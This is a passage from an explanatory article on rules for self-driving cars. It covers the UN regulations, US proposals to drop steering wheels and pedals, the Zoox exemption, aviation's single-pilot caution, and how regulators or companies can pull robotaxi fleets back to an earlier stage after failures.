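Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. UN News reported in June that they would enter into force in roughly a month, but according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official at the UN's vehicle standards body told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The accounts differ partly because the forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals. Those countries have six months to object from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) issued the treaty notice. Unless more than a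 fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027.

The 1998 agreement includes the United States, China and Canada and has no mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a vote establishes the rules under this agreement, and each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of them. The June vote therefore didn't change US law. China's representative told the drafters that China was preparing more detailed national rules based on the UN text.

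Monitoring may prove the most useful part of the rules, because a car's crash rate can change even if its software doesn't. In October 2026, the US regulator proposed standards for optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment that other drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way, for instance by cutting in front of it. If they did, crash data from before the lamps would be a poor guide to later crash rates. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, says more broadly that the rules should mark the start of an evolving framework and don't definitively validate the technology.

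### Taking out the wheel and the pedals

The United States has proposed removing a different kind of human control, the physical controls inside a car. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting cars that people never drive do without a brake pedal. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes another NHTSA proposal, to drop manual controls for indicators and headlights. The agency's head said in July that it would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for a steering wheel, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

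The brake proposal keeps the existing limits on stopping distance, measured from the moment the computer sends the command to brake. According to Mondaq, equipment on board would have to control the brakes, so a manufacturer couldn't rely on signals from outside the car. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that manufacturers must still fit the brake pedal or get an exemption until a final rule takes effect.

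Exemptions for cars without manual controls have so far been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors stopped work on its Origin, which was designed without manual controls, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty, according to Transport Topics (2026). On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi, covering parts of eight safety standards. Zoox also needs permission from the states. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the agency will control where and how Zoox operates through authorisations that it can widen as the technology matures. NHTSA therefore decides on each stage of the release and can review evidence from one stage before allowing the next.

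The United States has no equivalent for most other driverless cars. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA says it is separately developing requirements for how safely these cars drive, and that it can still investigate defects and oversee recalls. But it has only just begun funding a three-year project to gather data for those requirements. The day after it announced the brake proposal, it withdrew a plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles. Manufacturers may therefore be allowed to remove the controls before there is any national standard for the software that replaces them.

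A steering wheel and pedals can be useful even in a car that normally has no driver. After the San Francisco power cut, people could drive stranded Waymo cars away because those cars have ordinary controls. A car without them needs a tow or some other way to move it. Controls also let a company bring back safety drivers after removing them. Waymo could do this if it found a serious flaw, but Zoox could not, because its cars have no driver's seat.

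### A step that regulators declined

In aviation, for example, the regulator EASA decided that the evidence wasn't good enough to let one pilot fly during the cruise on long flights while the other rested. Airbus and Dassault had worked on plans for such flights. The change looked small, because both pilots would stay on board and be at the controls for take-off and landing. EASA had commissioned a study of the risks, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

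The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could adequately show that flying with one pilot at the controls while the other rests would be as safe as flying with two at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, and nobody would be there to notice a mistake. A trip to the toilet would leave the controls unattended. The resting pilot could come back, but people who have just woken up think slowly for several minutes. On Air France 447, the captain returned from his rest and didn't recognise the stall.

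EASA decided to first study whether smarter cockpits could make two-pilot flights safer. This caution is easier to justify for airliners than for robotaxis. Human drivers crash often, so a careful trial can show an improvement within a few million miles. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a trial could hardly detect an increase. If one happens every five million flights, for example, an airline would need to complete 15 million flights without one to show, by the rule above, that the new arrangement was no more dangerous. A single accident during that trial could kill several hundred people.

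### When people should take control back

A staged release is safer if the company decides in advance what would make it return to the previous stage. After a serious failure, it will be under pressure to keep the service running and may persuade itself that the failure is unlikely to recur.

For common events, a count can be the trigger. Suppose a fleet normally has two injury crashes a month. By chance alone, it would have six or more in only about 2% of months, so six would be a good reason to pause and investigate. The limit has to rise with the distance driven, or a growing fleet would reach it without becoming more dangerous.

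Some failures should count the first time they happen. The Cruise crash showed that the car could move with a person trapped underneath it, and waiting for a second case would have been indefensible. One case should also be enough when a car hits someone its sensors detected, or when a company can't explain what its car did. The cars all share the same software, so every one of them probably has the same flaw.

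People can take back control without sitting in the driver's seat. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses picked up and dropped off children. Waymo declined, pointing to its low rate of injury crashes, and recalled the software in December. A low overall crash rate doesn't show that the cars are safe for children crossing in front of a bus. The district's request seems the better response, since it would have taken the cars off the road only during the hours when they were known to fail.

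Putting safety drivers back is a weaker remedy than it looks for a failure that happens once in several hundred thousand miles, because few people could stay alert for it. Safety drivers work better while the company tests a correction on the roads where the car failed, with two people in each car and short shifts. If a fault affects every car, it is likely to be more reliable to stop the fleet or, if enough remote assistants are on duty, to require their approval for one kind of manoeuvre.

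Someone other than the company should also be able to order a return to an earlier stage, because the company loses money when it orders one. California's suspension of Cruise's permits worked because the state had issued a separate permit for each stage. Zoox's federal authorisations could work the same way if NHTSA is as willing to narrow them as to widen them. In Britain, the government will have to assess every year whether the self-driving fleet still meets the safety principles, so it will review safety regularly rather than only after a crash.
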